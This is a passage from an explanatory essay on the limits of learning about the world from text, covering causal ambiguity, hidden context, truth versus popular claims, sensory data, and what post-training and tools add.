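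Merrill and colleagues say their proofs don't cover natural languages, which they expect to be harder. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) tested trained models and found that they became substantially worse at emulating meaning when an expression's value could change with its context. English has such expressions, including pronouns and words like "here".

### Several causes for the same text

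A learner that knows what all the words refer to may still be unable to tell what caused a text. Suppose a hospital's records show that 80% of patients who took a drug recovered, compared with 50% of those who didn't. The drug may work, or it may do nothing and doctors may give it to all the mild cases and none of the severe ones, when 80% of mild cases and 50% of severe cases get better anyway. If the records don't mention severity, both explanations predict the next record equally well, so even a million more records won't show which is right.

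A researcher could settle the question by giving the drug to patients at random. If half of all cases are mild, the second explanation implies that 65% of patients will recover with or without the drug. A network in pretraining can't run a trial, so it can at best divide its probability between the two explanations.

But researchers do run trials and publish the results. The two explanations lead to different predictions for a report that begins "When we assigned the drug at random, the recovery rate was". So a network that only reads can still learn from experiments that other people have done. The problem remains for questions that nobody has tested, including many that people would most like a model to answer.

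The evidence may also be scattered over many documents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can put such evidence together. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about five unnamed places, each given a label like "City 50337". A typical statement gave the place's distance, with some error added, from a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. The model saw about 5,000 statements for each place, none of which identified it.

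Afterwards the model could say that City 50337 was Paris and answer questions about its country and food. Across all five places, it gave correct answers more often than a baseline that controlled for lucky guesses. The researchers didn't show it any of the statements again or let it reason in writing, so it had probably combined the evidence during training. When they gave up to 200 statements in a prompt to a copy that hadn't been trained on them, also without written reasoning, it essentially failed.

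Four other tasks gave similar results. In one, the model was given only pairs of inputs and outputs, such as 19 and 6, and could sometimes describe the rule, in this case dividing by 3 and rounding down. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four of the tasks given to both models.

Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable, particularly in smaller models learning complicated structures. GPT-3.5 failed to learn some of the 19 rules it was trained on. Its estimates of distances to faraway cities were off by an average of 283 kilometres, and it did worse on cities within 2,000 kilometres, which were not in the training data. These were also chat models that could already locate Paris, so the results show how a model can add to its knowledge of the world, but not how it would first acquire it.

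The evidence in the task also fit only one answer, because accurate distances from three well-chosen cities are enough to fix a point on the globe. The task therefore shows that a model can find the right answer from scattered evidence, but it doesn't test what happens when the evidence fits two answers, as the hospital records do.

*I Predict Therefore I Am* does allow for ambiguity in its theoretical result, which assumes that hidden concepts generate the text and that different concepts may produce the same words. Under certain conditions, next-token prediction then produces internal representations that approximately encode the logarithm of each concept's probability given the text. But those probabilities can still be evenly divided between concepts. Even a network's perfect representation of the hospital's situation would not reveal whether the drug works.

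### What the writer could see

Writers respond to their circumstances, much of which they never write down. A predictor that has only the text can at best average over the circumstances the writer might have been in. Corielli (2026) argues in *The Need for an External Observer* that this average is a good guide to a particular situation only if the text contains nearly everything about the situation that affects the next word.

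Even a perfect predictor can assign a high probability to the wrong explanation of a text. Suppose a device prints 0s and 1s, either by strictly alternating them or by tossing a fair coin for each symbol. It is now tossing coins but by luck has printed 010101. A perfect predictor gives the alternating mode a probability of 0.9, so it assigns a probability of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 to the next symbol being 0, although the true chance is 0.5. Its uncertainty about that symbol is 0.29 bits, while someone who could see that the device was tossing coins would have an uncertainty of 1 bit.

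Corielli calls this difference a "sufficiency gap". Better training can't close it, because the predictor has made no mistake with the information it has. The predictor is also well calibrated, since overall it is right 95% of the time when it is 95% sure of the next symbol. It is overconfident here because the text happens to be misleading, and a person who had only the text would do no better.

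Raising the temperature, so that the program chooses less probable symbols more often, doesn't help either. If the device really is alternating, a temperature of 2 increases the chance of generating the wrong symbol from 5% to 19%.

Outside information helps if it is reliable enough. Suppose a technician who is right 80% of the time reports that the device is tossing coins. The probability of the alternating mode falls to (0.2 × 0.9)/(0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69, so the predictor still favours the wrong explanation. The technician would have to be right more than 90% of the time for the predictor to favour coin tossing. Only a report that is certain to be right would reduce the probability of the alternating mode to zero. A web search or the output of a program can give a language model outside information, but the model must also have learned how much weight to give it.

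To find out how much circumstances matter in real language, Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, split the uncertainty about a speaker's meaning M after reading an utterance U into two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first part remains even for a listener who knows the context C. The second is what the context would clear up. If there are K possible meanings, and *h* is the entropy of whether a guess is right or wrong, then

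accuracy ≤ 1 − (H(M | U) − *h*) / log₂(K − 1)

This limit applies to any learner that has only the utterance, whatever it was trained on.

Cheng and Cotterell tested it on about 905,000 short subtitles from Chinese television. Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun when it is obvious, so someone might ask a friend after dinner, "Have chewing gum?" About 20% of the subtitles leave out the pronoun. The calculated limit on accuracy in identifying the right pronoun was about 94% across all the subtitles. Using the pronoun if there is one and otherwise guessing "I" gets 85%, and small networks trained on the internal activity of six models did little better.

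Three of the six models had also learned from images. This didn't help much, presumably because nobody showed them the scene in which the characters were speaking. Experience of the world in training can't make up for missing information about the specific situation.

But the experiment is a hard case because it used single subtitles without the preceding dialogue, and language models usually see much more context. Novelists and journalists also write for readers who aren't present, so they have to describe most of the circumstances their readers need. Text messages between friends probably leave out more, as do questions from users who assume the model can see their screen.

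### What people would say and what is true

A text can describe its circumstances fully and still be wrong. If 70% of websites give the wrong date for a battle, a perfect predictor of those websites gives that date a probability of 0.7. Further training on them would bring a model's estimate closer to 0.7, even though the date is wrong.

A model may also have the right answer and not give it. Suppose a network had worked out a cure for Alzheimer's disease from the medical literature and was given the prompt "The cure for Alzheimer's disease is". It should assign the cure almost no probability, because nobody who has written such a sentence knew it. "Still unknown" is a better prediction, and so is the name of a quack remedy. Adding that the passage comes from a textbook published in 2050 would hardly help, because text on today's internet that claims to be from 2050 is most likely fiction.

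In the milder case of the "Professor Smith" experiment, a model answered more questions truthfully when the prompt suggested a careful author. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, reports a similar gap between knowing and doing. Models represent what a speaker intends more reliably than they act on it.

Richard Sutton's objection is more general. In the 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that language models have no "ground truth". An animal expects something to happen, finds out whether it does, and adjusts. Only what a person said can prove a language model's prediction wrong. Sutton added that a deployed model doesn't learn from surprises, because its parameters don't change when events turn out differently from what it wrote.

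In his first point, he overlooks how much text records what happened, as the doctors' case histories do. People or machines also write down football results, weather logs, election counts and program output, but events determine what they write.

True beliefs also tend to help predict more kinds of text than false ones do. The actual date of the battle helps predict soldiers' letters, tax records and the dates of other battles, while a wrong date helps only with texts that repeat the mistake. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites experiments in which models were trained on claims from two sources, and on other text that agreed with one source and contradicted the other. The models absorbed more from the source that the other text supported. So a network can learn which sources to trust without anyone labelling their claims as true or false.

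Records are still a biased sample of events. Bender and Koller mention four-legged dogs. Nearly all dogs have four legs, but writers seldom say so. Newspapers report plane crashes but not safe landings, and scientists are less likely to publish experiments that found nothing. A perfect predictor would account for these habits when predicting text, but it could recover the true frequencies only if other texts revealed them. Sutton's second point also holds for pretraining, in which a network is trained on text about the results of other people's actions and never acts itself.

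### Learning from the senses

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that text is too narrow a source for learning about the world. On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2024, he compared a language model's training text, about 2 × 10^13 bytes, with what a child sees. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes per second. That comes to roughly 10^15 bytes, or 50 times as much data as the training text. Most of what the child learns about how objects move and fall is too obvious for anyone to write down.

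Comparing byte counts exaggerates the difference. Most of the information in images is unpredictable detail, and Rothschild's comparison of *War and Peace* with half a minute of video suggests how much more a byte of text can convey about the things people care about. Rothschild points out that, as of 2024, only AI systems with extensive training on language could reason across many subjects. Systems trained on video had trouble even producing sensible continuations. People blind from birth learn about the world without any of the visual data in LeCun's calculation, although they have touch and hearing.

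LeCun accepts that predicting every pixel is hopeless, so the networks he proposes predict an abstract summary of what comes next in a video and leave out details like the exact movement of leaves. His case is strongest for knowledge that people rarely put into words, such as how a towel folds when someone picks it up by one corner. Another advantage of video is that the next frame depends on what happens, not on anyone's opinion.

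But watching has some of the same limits as reading. A network that saw thousands of hours of doctors handing out the drug couldn't learn whether it works without seeing how ill the patients were. To find out, it would need to intervene or learn from someone who had. This is closer to Sutton's view that intelligence comes from acting and observing the results.

### What post-training adds

Post-training can change the kind of text a model learns to predict. When developers train a model on worked answers to questions, it still predicts text, but the text now comes from people who answer questions carefully. This makes the model more likely to use what it has learned, though it doesn't directly train the model to go beyond what those people knew.

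Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers rewards the right answer even if most people would have written a wrong one, but it works only where a reliable check exists. For most other questions, developers rely on ratings from people or from other models. Cheng and Cotterell describe human ratings as a signal about whether communication succeeded, which ordinary text doesn't contain. But a rater can prefer a wrong answer that sounds right, and the model then learns to produce more answers like it.

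Developers also train models to use tools. A model that can search the web or read a user's files can find some of the information missing from its prompt. A model that can run code can test two explanations of a bug instead of dividing its probability between them. It can then get evidence from experiments as well as from text, though it still can't run an experiment like a drug trial by itself.

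*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes training a predictor to distinguish what is true from what people say. The predictor would treat "the battle was in 1415" and "someone wrote that the battle was in 1415" as different statements, each with its own probability. The paper argues that such a predictor would keep all the information that ordinary next-token prediction requires, and suggests testing it by asking about the same claim in both forms and checking that the answers are consistent.
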